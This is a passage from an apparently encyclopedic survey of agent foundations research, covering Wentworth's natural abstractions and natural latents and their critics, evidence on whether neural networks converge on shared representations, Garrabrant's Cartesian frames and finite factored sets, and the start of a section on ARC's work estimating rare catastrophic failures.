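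A year later, in *The Plan* (2022), Wentworth wrote that the algorithms "basically didn't happen". He and Jeffery Andrade had failed to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A "local" version worked well on a small network that generates handwritten digits. Wentworth later said that success there had only required changing the image in some natural way, a much lower bar than moving one person's head.

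He attributed part of the delay to conferences and training new researchers. He still thought the theory was ahead of schedule, because he had proved that natural abstractions take the form of maximum-entropy distributions, which assume nothing beyond a few fixed averages. His next step was to implement the algorithms the proof implied. He acknowledged that theory running ahead of practice can be a sign that it has lost touch with reality, but the gap was too small to worry him yet.

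### The image editor

By the end of 2023 natural latents had become the centre of the work. Wentworth and Lorell then spent three to four months on an image editor. They wanted to find natural latents inside a standard image-generating network and let users change them, hoping that the edits would match how people think about a picture and that users' reactions would show where the theory was wrong. They took the easiest shortcut at every step, expecting to learn something even if the editor failed. The editor did not work well, they learned little, and Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake". Several weeks of work on fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

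At the end of 2024, Wentworth claimed that natural latents had "basically solved" the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics, its poor handling of approximation. The claim holds for small errors in mediation and redundancy but not for small differences between two agents' predictions, as he and Lorell had shown in June 2024 with their million-bit channel.

He had also largely given up hope that the field would soon agree on a common approach, which had been a main source of his optimism. He put the probability of a good outcome below 50 per cent and estimated that he and Lorell needed to be three or four times as productive to be on track.

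| Report | Claimed milestone | Next step | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Telephone Theorem and a second theorem on summaries | A program that extracts abstractions from a simulation | No such program by the end of 2022 |
| December 2021 | Progress on abstraction, the first part of the plan | Algorithms to demonstrate by mid-2022 | The Game of Life attempt failed, and a small image network gave a partial success |
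| December 2022 | Proof of the maximum-entropy form | Algorithms based on the proof | The focus moved to natural latents |
| December 2023 | Natural latents | A product that gives feedback from users | The image editor failed |
| December 2024 | Approximation "basically solved" | Another project with an image network | The focus moved to finding a new starting point |
| December 2025 | Natural latents as "a major foothold" | The next foothold, not yet identified | Next update due around the end of 2026 |

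The programme produced theorems fairly steadily, but not the predicted tools. The theorems are milestones only if the theory is the right one, and the tools would have tested that.

### What was still missing in 2025

In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth describes natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold anyone has on the core problem, and his main work is now to find the next one. The theory has many gaps. For a gas, natural latents might identify temperature, pressure and volume as the variables that matter, but they do not give the law that relates them. The theory also offers no way to generate a realistic small patch of a system from its high-level summary.

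How to represent high-level knowledge also remains unsettled. Wentworth notices that almost every technical diagram, from electronic circuits to dependency graphs, consists of boxes joined by lines, and wonders whether this format suits all natural abstractions. One reader thought the format reflected human limits, since nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98 °C rather than −96 °C, which would need too many arrows for anyone to follow. If so, the format is common mainly because people can follow it, rather than because of how the world is structured.

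Wentworth's other route starts from minds. He would train several networks on images or video, look for structures that recur in all of them, and work back to the patterns in the world that produced them. He considers this route much less developed and thinks its foundation will probably be singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible weights.

A commenter objected that the standard version of that theory describes a Bayesian learner that considers every possible setting of the weights, whereas real training changes the weights in small steps. Small steps would take time exponential in 1,000 to find a solution with 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place, but time exponential only in 50 if training can assemble the solution from useful pieces of at most 50 parts. The commenter, who had not worked the argument out mathematically,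 concluded that what a network learns depends on which intermediate steps are useful, so two networks could end up with different concepts of the same world.

### Two reviews of the mathematics

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of the programme in March 2023, before the work on natural latents. They separated the claim that many kinds of mind learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. They also formally proved several results that Wentworth had only sketched. Their main criticisms were that no theorem showed that a learning system would acquire these abstractions, that the programme had run few experiments, and that its loose mathematics made it hard to tell exactly what Wentworth had proved.

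Nate Soares of MIRI, who called that review more thorough than his own, had pursued the same idea some years earlier. He liked Wentworth's intuitions but found his technical results "oversold and underwhelming", and objected to two theorems in particular.

In the first definition, Wentworth takes an infinite collection of variables and repeatedly erases one, redrawing it from its distribution given the others. The abstraction is whatever this process never changes. Soares could not get a useful result from this definition for a finite collection, and the world contains only finitely many windows or trees.

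Coin tosses show the difficulty. Suppose a coin's bias is unknown, with every value equally likely, and someone repeatedly picks one of its tosses at random and redraws it using the probability of heads estimated from the other tosses. The share of heads never changes if there are infinitely many tosses, but with 1,000 it drifts, and after about 500,000 redraws only 37 per cent of its original distance from one half remains on average. With any finite number of tosses, no information about the original ones eventually remains, so the abstraction is empty. The drift is slow, however, which suggests that a finite version is possible, as Soares also thought. Natural latents later provided a definition that works for two parts of any size.

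Soares also criticised the extended Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. For tosses of a bent coin, the number of heads summarises everything the tosses reveal about the bias. The theorem shows that when such a short summary exists, the observations must follow a distribution from a convenient family that includes the normal distribution. Wentworth hoped this would apply wherever only a little information connects distant parts of the world.

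Soares pointed out that the theorem assumes that a short summary exists, which is what needs explaining. Data that depend on a single hidden number may not have one. For example, if someone measures a length many times and the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, in which enormous errors are fairly common, no summary shorter than the full list of measurements keeps everything they reveal about the length. Wentworth agreed that this was a "great big gap in the current theorems". Natural latents do not close the gap, because the redundancy condition assumes that each part reveals the latent variable and does not explain when this will happen.

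Soares also criticised Wentworth's argument that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents. In one example, a trader offers a market made up of Alice and Bob a package that costs Alice $1 and gives Bob $3, and Alice refuses. The trader then offers the reverse, and Bob refuses, so each of them misses a certain gain of $2. Soares replied that two capable people would accept both packages or agree to share the proceeds. Wentworth changed his mind during his conversation with Soares.

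Wentworth generally defended his loose mathematics by saying he was aiming for a physicist's virtues rather than a mathematician's. Soares answered that physicists use equations that work in finite cases and ignore problems that arise at infinity, while Wentworth's theorem worked only at infinity. Soares then charitably read Wentworth as regarding his theorems as merely suggestive, but Wentworth rejected this reading in a comment on a draft.

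### Natural for whom

Soares also guessed that if the definition is loose enough to cover windows, there will be very many natural abstractions, and a mind's architecture, training and goals will determine which ones it uses. Charlie Steiner had made a similar complaint in December 2022. In February 2024 Martín Soto published a conversation with Wentworth in which Soto argued that natural abstractions depend on the observer. The theorem about Alice and Bob partly supports Soto, because it requires them to divide the world in the same way.

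Alfred Harwood went further that November and argued that abstractions are not natural. He thought two systems will share them only if they are alike in other respects, such as their environment, senses, goals and the pressures that shaped them. Wentworth agreed that they need roughly the same environment, but thought that different senses only delay convergence. People cannot see radio waves, for example, but found the concept useful once their science was advanced enough. He also thought that different goals should not prevent convergence as long as both systems develop general abilities, and said that a failure to converge in that case would refute the hypothesis.

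This answer makes the hypothesis clearer but harder to test on current networks, because a network that lacks some human concept may not have general enough abilities yet.

Other critics doubted that shared concepts would be precise enough to use. In the comments on the 2022 *Plan*, one reader argued that an AI could learn the concept "tree" and still disagree with people about whether a palm is a tree. Safety might depend on such borderline cases. Wentworth replied that a concept is not a definition with a sharp edge but a cluster of similar things, summarised by features such as its centre and spread. The reader answered that the centre and spread would shift a little with the training data, so two minds with nearly the same cluster could still classify many borderline cases differently. That remains a serious problem if a powerful system looks for extreme cases, which are likely to lie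 near the edges.

### Toy cases and retargeted minds

Similar disagreements continued in comments on the 2025 update. One commenter thought that Wentworth and Lorell had jumped from a few examples to a general theory, making the theory "overly simplistic and probably basically useless". The theory uses the same definition for a particular rigid body and for a category such as "tree", although introductory linguistics courses teach the difference between the two. The commenter also doubted that concepts such as love and humour would be natural for an AI, because they may depend on how the human mind works.

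Another commenter agreed that the results improve the understanding of "some extremely toy cases", and compared searching for a formula for good concepts to searching for the formula for a strong economy. The commenter estimated that about 10,000 people in history have contributed at least as much to the understanding of concepts.

In a reply, another writer strongly disputed that estimate. This writer was unsure whether the mathematics is very useful, but ranked Wentworth third in the philosophy of alignment, behind Eliezer Yudkowsky and Douglas Hofstadter, for his clear essays and his insistence on finding the right concepts first. The critic then conceded that the number might be closer to 1,000, and placed Wentworth "very likely in the top 10" for the understanding of alignment he had shown publicly. So the two disagreed less about Wentworth than about whether natural latents are a large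 part of a theory of concepts.

They also discussed Wentworth's plan for using such a theory. In *The Plan* (2023), he proposes to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and then "Retarget the Search", which means pointing the AI's general problem-solving ability at that concept. The critic found this implausible, arguing that a mind's values are spread throughout it and not stored in one replaceable place. The critic's example was a person on a desert island who had been edited to spend 50 years on one problem in number theory. To make progress, the person would have to ask good questions, including why they were working on this problem at all.

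Another commenter replied that people can easily plan for goals they don't have, and that these plans are not much worse than the ones they make for their own goals. The commenter concluded that planning ability can be separated from goals, at least for short periods, and that an edit might make the switch permanent. The critic later became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, but still doubted that an edit could give an AI human values. If the critic is right, even a complete theory of shared concepts would not be enough to carry out the last step of the plan.

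### Evidence from neural networks

The hypothesis is an empirical claim, and most of the evidence comes from people outside the programme. In the best-known argument, the Platonic representation hypothesis, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola argued in 2024 that networks trained on different data for different tasks are coming to represent the world in the same way. Arb Research's entry on *Natural abstractions* includes their paper among the agenda's outputs.

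Huh and his colleagues gave pictures to image networks and the pictures' captions to language models. For each item, they found the ten others that each network represented as most similar, its neighbours, and counted how many of these two networks shared. Larger and better language models agreed more with image networks. The best score was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01 among roughly a thousand items, so the agreement is real, but most neighbours still differ. They left open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a genuine difference.

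Later work strengthened one part of the case and weakened another. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell learned to translate between different language models' internal codes for texts, without any examples of the same text in both codes. This is possible only if the two codes have a similar overall shape. In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić showed that common similarity measures give higher scores to larger networks even when there is no real similarity. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

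Akarsh Kumar and colleagues found a concrete case of Quine's problem, in which models behave alike but differ inside. They compared networks that each draw a single image, such as a skull. Visitors to a website had bred some over many generations by choosing the pictures they liked, and the researchers trained others in the standard way to produce the same pictures. Changing one weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth, while such changes in the trained network tended to distort the whole picture. These networks are tiny and learned one image each, so the result may not hold for large ones.

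Wentworth prefers to study image networks because he ultimately wants to understand the physical world, and words are already high-level human descriptions of it. Some interpretability researchers told him in 2024 that text is much cleaner than pixels and corresponds more naturally to human concepts. That correspondence is also a reason for caution about evidence from language models, because a model trained on billions of sentences about dogs may have learned the concept from people and not from the structure of the world. Photographs have the same weakness to a lesser degree, because people choose what to photograph.

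Direct comparisons between language models and people have given mixed results. In 2025 Chen Shani and colleagues tested language models on categories from classic psychology experiments. The models grouped items into broadly the same categories as people, but were much worse at capturing which members are typical, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Even if models and people agreed perfectly, the models might have copied human concepts from human data rather than learned them from the world itself. In that case researchers can still hope to find those concepts inside present models, but an AI that learned mainly from its own experience might not have them. Only models trained on data that people did not select or describe could show that the concepts come from the world.

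## Cartesian frames and finite factored sets

Scott Garrabrant's two frameworks address how to divide a world into parts, whereas natural latents and condensation start from a world already divided. Cartesian frames deal with the boundary between an agent and its environment, and finite factored sets deal with the choice of variables for describing a situation. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant objected that older models of agency assume one set of variables and provide no way to switch to another set or level of detail.

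### An umbrella as a table

A Cartesian frame is a table with an agent's choices as rows, the states of its environment as columns and the resulting worlds in the cells. For a person deciding whether to take an umbrella before knowing the weather, the rows are taking it and leaving it, and the columns are the possible kinds of weather.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
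| Leave | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

An event is a set of worlds. The agent can ensure an event if some row contains only worlds in that event, and can prevent it if some row contains none of them. The agent controls an event if it can both ensure and prevent it. The person in this example controls whether they have an umbrella. They can ensure that they stay dry by taking the umbrella, but they cannot prevent staying dry, because they also stay dry if they leave it at home on a sunny day. They can neither ensure nor prevent rain, since every row has one rainy world and one sunny one.

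An event is observable if the agent can choose any two of its options and take one if the event happens and the other if it doesn't. So for every pair of rows, the table must also have a row that matches the first wherever the event happens and the second wherever it doesn't. The table has the rows "take" and "leave" but no row for taking the umbrella only if it rains, so this person cannot respond to rain. Adding that row and one for taking the umbrella only if it doesn't rain would make rain observable.

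| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

Rain is now observable, because combining any two of the four rows in this way gives one of the four again. The person can also now ensure that they have an umbrella exactly when it rains. The theory defines observing the rain as having these options, so nothing in the table has to represent eyes or a weather forecast.

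Garrabrant proved that if the table has at least one cell, an agent cannot both observe and control the same event. If the person could observe whether they had an umbrella, they could combine "leave" and "take" into a choice that matches "leave" in worlds where they have an umbrella and "take" in worlds where they don't. They would then have left the umbrella at home in any world where they had it and taken it in any world where they lacked it, which is a contradiction.

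### Changing the boundary and the level of detail

Mathematicians already knew tables of this kind as Chu spaces and had a method for comparing them. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) uses that method and discusses how it might be useful in decision theory and formal epistemology. Garrabrant (2021) announced the paper and credited Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild with rewriting it for philosophers.

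A map from one frame to another, called a morphism, has two parts. One part sends each row of the first table to a row of the second, and the other sends each column of the second table back to a column of the first. For every row of the first table and column of the second, the two tables must give the same world once the map has supplied the missing column or row. If such a map exists, the second agent can ensure everything that the first can. The two-row umbrella table has a map to the four-row one, which sends "take" to "take" and "leave" to "leave". No map goes in the other direction, because no row of the two-row table gives the same worlds as "take only if it rains".

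The level of detail can also change. Suppose the only thing that matters is whether the person gets wet. "Take" and "take only if it rains" now have the same outcomes, dry in both rain and sun, while "leave" and "take only if it is sunny" both give wet in the rain and dry in the sun. The four-row table now has only two distinct rows, the same two as in the small table. At this level, being able to respond to rain adds nothing, but the person can still ensure that they stay dry.

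A third kind of change moves the boundary between agent and environment. If the person has a partner who decides whether to bring a raincoat, the agent can be the person alone, with the partner's decision in the columns, or the couple, with that decision in the rows. Garrabrant calls the person a subagent of the couple. Whatever the partner decides, the person's two choices match two of the couple's rows, so the couple can do anything the person can. The formal definition uses a frame in which the agent picks a world and the environment does nothing. Every map from the person's frame to that one must pass through the couple's frame.

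### Why Garrabrant went on to factored sets

In Filan's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, a 2021 episode of AXRP, Garrabrant said Cartesian frames had left him unsatisfied. He had wanted to derive ideas such as time from something simpler, but a frame takes one such idea for granted. Any row can be combined with any column, so one can change the agent's choice and hold the environment fixed. He wanted to know what it is about a set of worlds that makes this possible. In the umbrella example, the question is why the weather would have been the same if the person had chosen differently.

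Garrabrant was also trying to get rid of loops. A chess player's prediction of a move's result influences the move, which influences the result. If the prediction is a simplified copy of the result, then an arrow from the result to the prediction completes a loop. Causal graphs, the diagrams of causes and effects that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made standard, don't allow loops. Garrabrant suspected that such loops come from treating a variable and a coarser copy of it as the same thing. He wanted a theory in which a coarse description never comes later than a detailed one, so that the outline of a result could come before the move and the full result could come after it.

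### Four ways to factor four worlds

A factorization of a set is a collection of partitions, each with at least two parts, such that choosing one part from each partition always leaves exactly one element in common. Each partition is called a factor and can be thought of as a question about the set's elements. A finite factored set is a finite set with a factorization. At Garrabrant's talk, Wentworth described a factored set more simply as a set with a coordinate system, in which each factor is one of the coordinates.

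Take the four umbrella worlds as the set. The numbers of parts in the factors must multiply to 4, so there is either one factor with four parts or two factors with two parts each. The first case gives one factorization, whose only factor puts each world in a part of its own. In the second case, each part of one factor must share exactly one world with each part of the other, so every part contains two worlds. There are three ways to divide four worlds into pairs:

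- by whether the person has an umbrella;
- by whether it rains;
- by whether the two match, meaning that the person has an umbrella if and only if it rains.

Any two of these questions together identify a single world. For example, "it rains" and "they don't match" leave only the world with rain and no umbrella. The three pairs of questions give three factorizations, and the trivial factorization makes four.

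The factorizations describe different situations. If the factors are the umbrella and the rain, the person decides about the umbrella without regard to the weather, and the two together determine the match. If the factors are the rain and the match, the basic facts are the weather and whether the person pays attention to it, and together they determine the umbrella.

A set with a prime number of elements has only one factorization, but a set of eight has 1,681. According to Garrabrant's slides for *Finite Factored Sets*, the sequence of these counts was missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which then held about 300,000 entries. He told Filan he saw the lookup as an unusually objective test of whether anyone had studied the idea before.

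### History, orthogonality and time

A partition of the possible outcomes can be read as a question, and its history is the smallest set of factors that determines the answer. If the factors are whether it rains and whether you carry an umbrella, the history of "does it rain?" contains only the rain factor, while the history of "do you carry an umbrella exactly when it rains?" contains both. In a finite factored set, every question has a unique smallest set, because if two sets of factors each determine the answer, so do the factors they share.

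Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. One partition is before another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before it if the two histories also differ. If the factors are revealed one at a time, a partition that is before another is always settled first or at the same time. A coarse partition is never later than a finer version of itself, since anything that settles the finer partition also settles the coarse one. Garrabrant wanted this property to break the loops.

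His slides illustrate the definitions with the Game of Life, where each cell depends only on itself and its neighbours at the previous step. The factors are the cells of the starting board. The history of a cell after two steps is the block of 25 starting cells that can affect it, and after three steps it is a block of 49. The earlier cell is before the later one if they are at most one row and one column apart, because the small block then lies inside the large one. The two cells are orthogonal if they are more than five rows or more than five columns apart, because their blocks don't overlap. Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, summarised the theory in his Alignment Newsletter in September 2021 and compared histories to light cones in physics, the regions of the past that could have influenced an event.

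Evidence can change histories. If someone learns that the umbrella matches the weather, only two worlds remain, and the umbrella cannot change unless the weather does too. The definition of history under evidence therefore also requires that, within the remaining worlds, the factors in the history can vary without restricting the factors outside it. Given the match, the umbrella's history includes the rain, so the umbrella and the rain are no longer orthogonal.

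Evidence can also make variables orthogonal. For two tosses from the bag of bent coins, the five factors are which coin is drawn and how each toss would land with each coin. The histories of both tosses include which coin is drawn, so the tosses are not orthogonal. Once the coin is known, the history of each toss contains only how that toss lands with that coin, so the tosses are orthogonal. The same method turns any causal graph into a factored set, by giving each variable one factor for every combination of its direct causes' values.

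### From structure to probability

A probability distribution on a factored set is the product of separate distributions on each factor, so the factors are always independent. Garrabrant's fundamental theorem holds that two partitions are orthogonal, given a third, exactly when they are conditionally independent in every such distribution. It is easy to show that orthogonality implies independence when nothing is conditioned on, because orthogonal partitions have no factor in common and so depend on separate sources of randomness. The converse is harder, because partitions that share a factor can still be independent under some particular probabilities.

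The umbrella example shows why the theorem has to consider every distribution. Let the umbrella and the rain be the factors, and let u be the probability of taking the umbrella. The umbrella matches the weather with probability u if it rains and 1 − u if it's sunny. The rain and the match share a factor, but they are independent when u is one half and dependent otherwise.

*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) later showed that such coincidences are rare. It proved that if an independence holds throughout even a small region of distributions, it holds in all of them, because independence is a polynomial equation in the probabilities, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere. Someone who sees that two variables are independent can therefore treat them as orthogonal, provided that the probabilities are in general position, meaning that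 they are not at one of the exceptional points.

### Which of two bits came first

Suppose a bit X is 1 with probability 0.3, and someone sends it down a faulty line that reverses it with probability 0.8, whatever the bit is. Let Z be 1 if the line reverses the bit. The received bit Y is X XOR Z, which is 1 when exactly one of X and Z is 1. An analyst who sees a long record of X and Y, but doesn't know which was sent and which was received, finds these frequencies:

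| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| X = 1 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1 |

X and Y are dependent. A causal graph with an arrow from X to Y fits the table exactly if Y is 1 with probability 0.8 when X is 0 and 0.2 when X is 1. A graph with the arrow reversed fits just as well if X is 1 with probability 0.63 when Y is 0 and 0.10 when Y is 1. So does a graph in which a hidden third variable causes both. The only independence these graphs can express is between X and Y, and none of the three has it, so the order of X and Y remains open.

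Garrabrant's method considers every partition of the four combinations, including Z, the partition by whether the two bits differ. The probability that X is 1 and the bits differ is 0.24, which equals 0.3 × 0.8, so X and Z are independent. If this independence comes from the structure, X and Z are orthogonal, and the order then follows in three steps.

1. The histories of X and Z have no factor in common.
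2. Anyone who knows Y and Z can work out X, so every factor in the history of X is in the history of Y or of Z. It can't be in that of Z, so the history of Y contains the whole history of X.
3. Z varies, so its history has at least one factor. Anyone who knows X and Y can work out Z, so that factor is in the history of X or of Y. It can't be in that of X, so it is in that of Y.

The history of Y therefore contains all of X's history and something more, so X is strictly before Y. Z is before Y by the same argument. The result holds for every finite factored set that could have produced the table, including those with hidden factors.

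The graph from X to Y leaves out the clue because 0.8 and 0.2 are separate parameters in it, with nothing to explain why they add up to 1. In the factored set, one number determines both, the chance of a reversal. If Y came first and X were drawn from probabilities that depend on Y, the independence of X and Z would require an even odder coincidence. Let p be the probability that Y is 1, and let a and b be the probabilities that X is 1 when Y is 1 and when Y is 0. Then p²a(1 − a) would have to equal (1 − p)²b(1 − b) exactly.

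For this table, the problem is the choice of variables, not graphs as such. An analyst who added Z as a third variable would find that X and Z are independent and the other pairs are not, and the ordinary method would then draw arrows from X and Z into Y. *Finite Factored Sets* (Bensinger and Garrabrant 2021), the transcript of a talk with the audience's comments, makes the complaint in general form. Pearl's method infers time from statistics and a list of variables that somebody supplied, which Garrabrant called "cheating". Five yes-or-no variables distinguish 32 worlds, which can be partitioned in more than 10²⁶ ways, and any of those partitions could have been a variable on the list.

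Garrabrant also sees the method as a way of choosing concepts. Suppose tickets carry a 0 or a 1 and are blue or green, and the number is independent of the colour. Call a ticket "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. Someone who thinks in terms of number and grueness sees two correlated variables, like X and Y. The calculation above finds a third variable, colour, and puts number and colour before grueness. Garrabrant suggested to Filan that the neurons of a trained network might be like grueness, mixtures of the variables that the network actually uses. He offered the ticket example as a proof of concept and did not expect anyone to apply the mathematics directly.

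### What the inference assumes

The argument depends most heavily on general position, and it fails if the line reverses exactly half of the bits. Y is then 1 half the time whatever X is, so X is independent of Y as well as of Z. If both independences were structural, X would share no factor with Y or Z. But Y and Z together determine X, so X would have no factors and could not vary. Since X does vary, no factored set fits, and the analyst learns that at least one of the independences is a coincidence, but not which one.

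Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the same point with two coins, but they bias the wrong one, making the first coin land on a given side 51 per cent of the time. The first coin's result is still independent of whether the two coins match, and would become dependent only if the second coin were biased.

Probabilities of exactly one half are common in systems that people design. The simplest unbreakable cipher combines each bit of a message with a random bit by XOR, and it works because the coded message is independent of the original. Garrabrant acknowledged to Filan that his theory and Pearl's both "don't believe in rational probabilities", although a reasoner with no information about two options will often give each a probability of one half. He proposed adding a group of symmetries to the factored set so that the theory could treat some parts as interchangeable, but he expected the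 fundamental theorem to need changes.

The method also needs a lot of data. Suppose Y really came first and was 1 with probability 0.63 instead of 0.62, with a and b as in the table. The bits would then differ 79.3 per cent of the time when X is 1 and 80.7 per cent of the time when X is 0. An analyst would need about 17,000 observations for that gap to reach twice its standard error. With fewer, the analyst could easily see an independence that isn't there and infer the wrong order. Garrabrant said the method makes most sense for a trial one can repeat "an obnoxious number of times".

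Even when the inference is correct, "before" is weaker than "causes". Suppose a barometer always shows the exact air pressure. The reading and the pressure are then the same partition of the set of possible worlds, so if the pressure is before the storm, the reading is too. But moving the needle by hand would not bring a storm. Garrabrant accepts this because he thinks that a variable is only the information it carries, and that it makes no sense to ask which of two perfect copies something depends on. Pearl's theory is largely about interventions like moving the needle, and in 2022 Chris van Merwijk asked on LessWrong what would replace Pearl's notation for them.

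Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, gives a condition under which "before" does imply causal influence. If every variable in a causal model has some randomness of its own, then a variable strictly before another is one of its direct or indirect causes. The condition rules out the barometer, which has no randomness of its own.

### Gases, thermometers and several levels at once

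By 2024 Matthias Mayer, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, and Magdalena Wache had rebuilt the theory in the ordinary language of random variables. Sam Eisenstat, who developed condensation, had contributed early ideas. Leon Lang, who had earlier reviewed the natural abstractions programme, and the computer scientist Holger Dell joined them on the resulting paper, which came out after MIRI had ended its agent foundations work. In the paper, a factored space model is a factored set together with a function that maps each element to an observation.

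Garrabrant and colleagues use the model for situations where some variables are exact functions of others. For example, the variables might be the energies of all the molecules in a gas, their average, and the reading of a slightly unreliable thermometer that responds to the average. Given the average, the individual energies provide no further information about the reading. The average also adds nothing if the individual energies are known, because they determine it. In a causal graph, these two facts would imply that the reading is independent of the gas. But the reading does depend on the gas, so no causal graph over these three variables can match their independences exactly.

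A factored space model handles this case. Its factors are the energies and the thermometer's error. Given the average, the history of the energies contains only energies, and the history of the reading contains only the error. Given the energies, the average can't vary, so its history is empty and overlaps with nothing. This matters when describing a system at several levels at once, because a high-level variable is usually a function of low-level ones. Similarly, each layer of a neural network is an exact function of the one before. Garrabrant and colleagues express interest in applying the model to neural networks but do not develop the idea.

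For any causal graph, the paper constructs a factored space in which orthogonality matches the graph's test for independence and "strictly before" matches "upstream of". Some distributions also have a factored space model that captures their independences exactly, but no graph that does.

### Infinite sets and decidability

The theory's restriction to finite sets matters because a question about an infinite set may have no history, meaning no smallest set of factors that determines its answer. In an infinite sequence of bits, with each bit a factor, the bits after any given position determine whether the sequence contains only finitely many 1s. No bit belongs to all of these sets, so the smallest sufficient set would have to be empty. But the answer varies between sequences, so an empty set cannot determine it.

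The fundamental theorem also fails. With infinitely many bits as factors, the questions of whether every bit is 0 and whether every bit is 1 each depend on all the factors, so they are not orthogonal. But when the bits are independent, at least one of the two sequences has probability zero, and an event of probability zero is independent of every event. The two questions are therefore independent in every distribution that the factors allow.

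Alexander Appel, co-author of infra-Bayesianism, wrote about sequences of factors in 2021. Mayer went much further in posts from 2023 and in his 2024 paper, which began as a master's thesis. He fixes a reference distribution, ignores events with probability zero under it, and lets the history vary with the observed value. With these changes, the fundamental theorem holds for infinitely many factors and for continuous variables.

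Mayer also showed that the reference distribution is necessary. In his counterexample, each value of an observed variable leaves four possible points, the corners of a rectangle. In a finite set, the two coordinates would then be independent given the observation. Here they are not, because any exact value of a continuous variable has probability zero, so conditional probabilities have to be calculated from small regions around it, and one corner's region is smaller than the others. With one choice of constants, each coordinate has a probability of 0.508 of being in its lower half. If the coordinates were independent, the probability that both are in their lower halves would be 0.258, but it is 0.254.

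The paper's one application to causal inference extends the two-bit example to real numbers. If one quantity is independent of its sum with a second, the first comes before the second. For example, if a household's rent is independent of its total spending, the rent comes before the rest of the spending. The result still assumes general position, and Mayer leaves a general method of causal discovery to further work.

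Another open problem was whether a computer can always decide, from a list of independences and dependences, if one variable must come before another. This is hard because the conclusion must hold in every factored set that fits the list, and there are infinitely many, with any number of factors. Mayer was writing up a proof of decidability in 2023. GreaterWrong's *Finite Factored Sets*, an index of LessWrong posts on the subject, has no post by him with decidability in its title. Its newest entry by anyone who has worked on the mathematics is Mayer's July 2025 notice of his paper. As of July 2026, the index had no entries from that year.

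### What readers made of it, and whether anyone has used it

The mathematics has had a good deal of checking. Ramana Kumar formalised the results on Cartesian frames in HOL, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and said in 2021 that he was doing the same for factored sets. Mayer found a second, shorter proof of the fundamental theorem. Kumar was at first confused by the importance the definitions give to the set of elements, which can be generated from the factors, as with Wentworth's coordinates. Filan wanted pictures, and Wache supplied some in December 2022. Her post has more votes on GreaterWrong's index than Garrabrant's original.

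Shah gave the fullest assessment by an outsider. He found the theory relevant to deep learning because a network learns its own features, while existing methods of causal inference require someone to supply them. He said he could follow each step of the fundamental theorem's proof but had no overall intuition for why the theorem is true. He also noted that the theory's two motivating applications, inference with learned features and a theory of agents inside their environment, had not yet been carried out beyond a few small examples.

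Later work has made little progress on defining agents and subagents. Garrabrant told Filan how he would define a subagent using finite factored sets. Suppose a team member's private deliberations affect the world only through the team's official decisions. Once those decisions are known, the deliberations are orthogonal to the world, which makes the member a subagent of the team. But the definition is symmetrical, so it makes the world a subagent of the team too. When Filan suggested restricting what counts as an agent, Garrabrant replied that he had no good reason to, since he was trying to avoid making that choice. He said he was a little more confused about how to define agents in the new framework than he had been before. His tentative idea was that learning something can change which variables come before others, and that agents might be systems in which different versions of this order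 disagree.

The first application has not reached real data either. Garrabrant's 2021 slides list inference from raw data as future work, the main text of *Factored space models* contains no experiment, and Mayer calls his example a toy. In January 2023 David Reber asked on LessWrong whether factored sets could help learn causal variables from raw input such as images, and the question received three comments.

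Causality researchers already had other ways to order two variables. At the 2021 talk, Mark Xu pointed out that some methods worked when the variables had independent errors that were not normally distributed. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens had used the independence of functions of variables to infer causes, but only for two binary variables.

The closest relative of Garrabrant's theory may be the additive noise method, which Jonas Peters, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf extended to discrete variables around 2010. It looks for a direction in which the effect equals a function of the cause plus an independent error. XOR is addition in which 1 + 1 = 0, so the faulty line is the method's smallest case. They tested it on both real and simulated data. Garrabrant's theory is more general because it covers any number of discrete variables and any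 partition of their values, but nobody has yet shown that it finds an order in real data that the older methods miss. In April 2025 Mayer listed *Factored space models* as submitted to the *Journal of Causal Inference*.

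## Heuristic explanations of neural networks at the Alignment Research Center

Garrabrant thought his theory might one day help people interpret the neurons of a trained network. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) start with the network and aim to explain formally why it behaves as it does, accurately enough to predict failures that testers would almost never see.

### Failures too rare to sample

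A model that fails on one input in a billion would fail about once a day if it answered a billion questions a day. A tester would need about a billion random inputs to see one failure on average, and would still have a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. Estimating the failure rate to within about 10 per cent would take about 100 failures, and so about 100 billion inputs.

In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman describes a training scheme for making catastrophic outputs less likely. A detector, perhaps made from several language models, labels each output as catastrophic or not. The trainers search for kinds of input that make catastrophic outputs more likely, and at the same time train the model to make them less likely. Both steps need an estimate of the probability of a catastrophic output, and sampling gives an estimate of zero until one appears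 in the samples.

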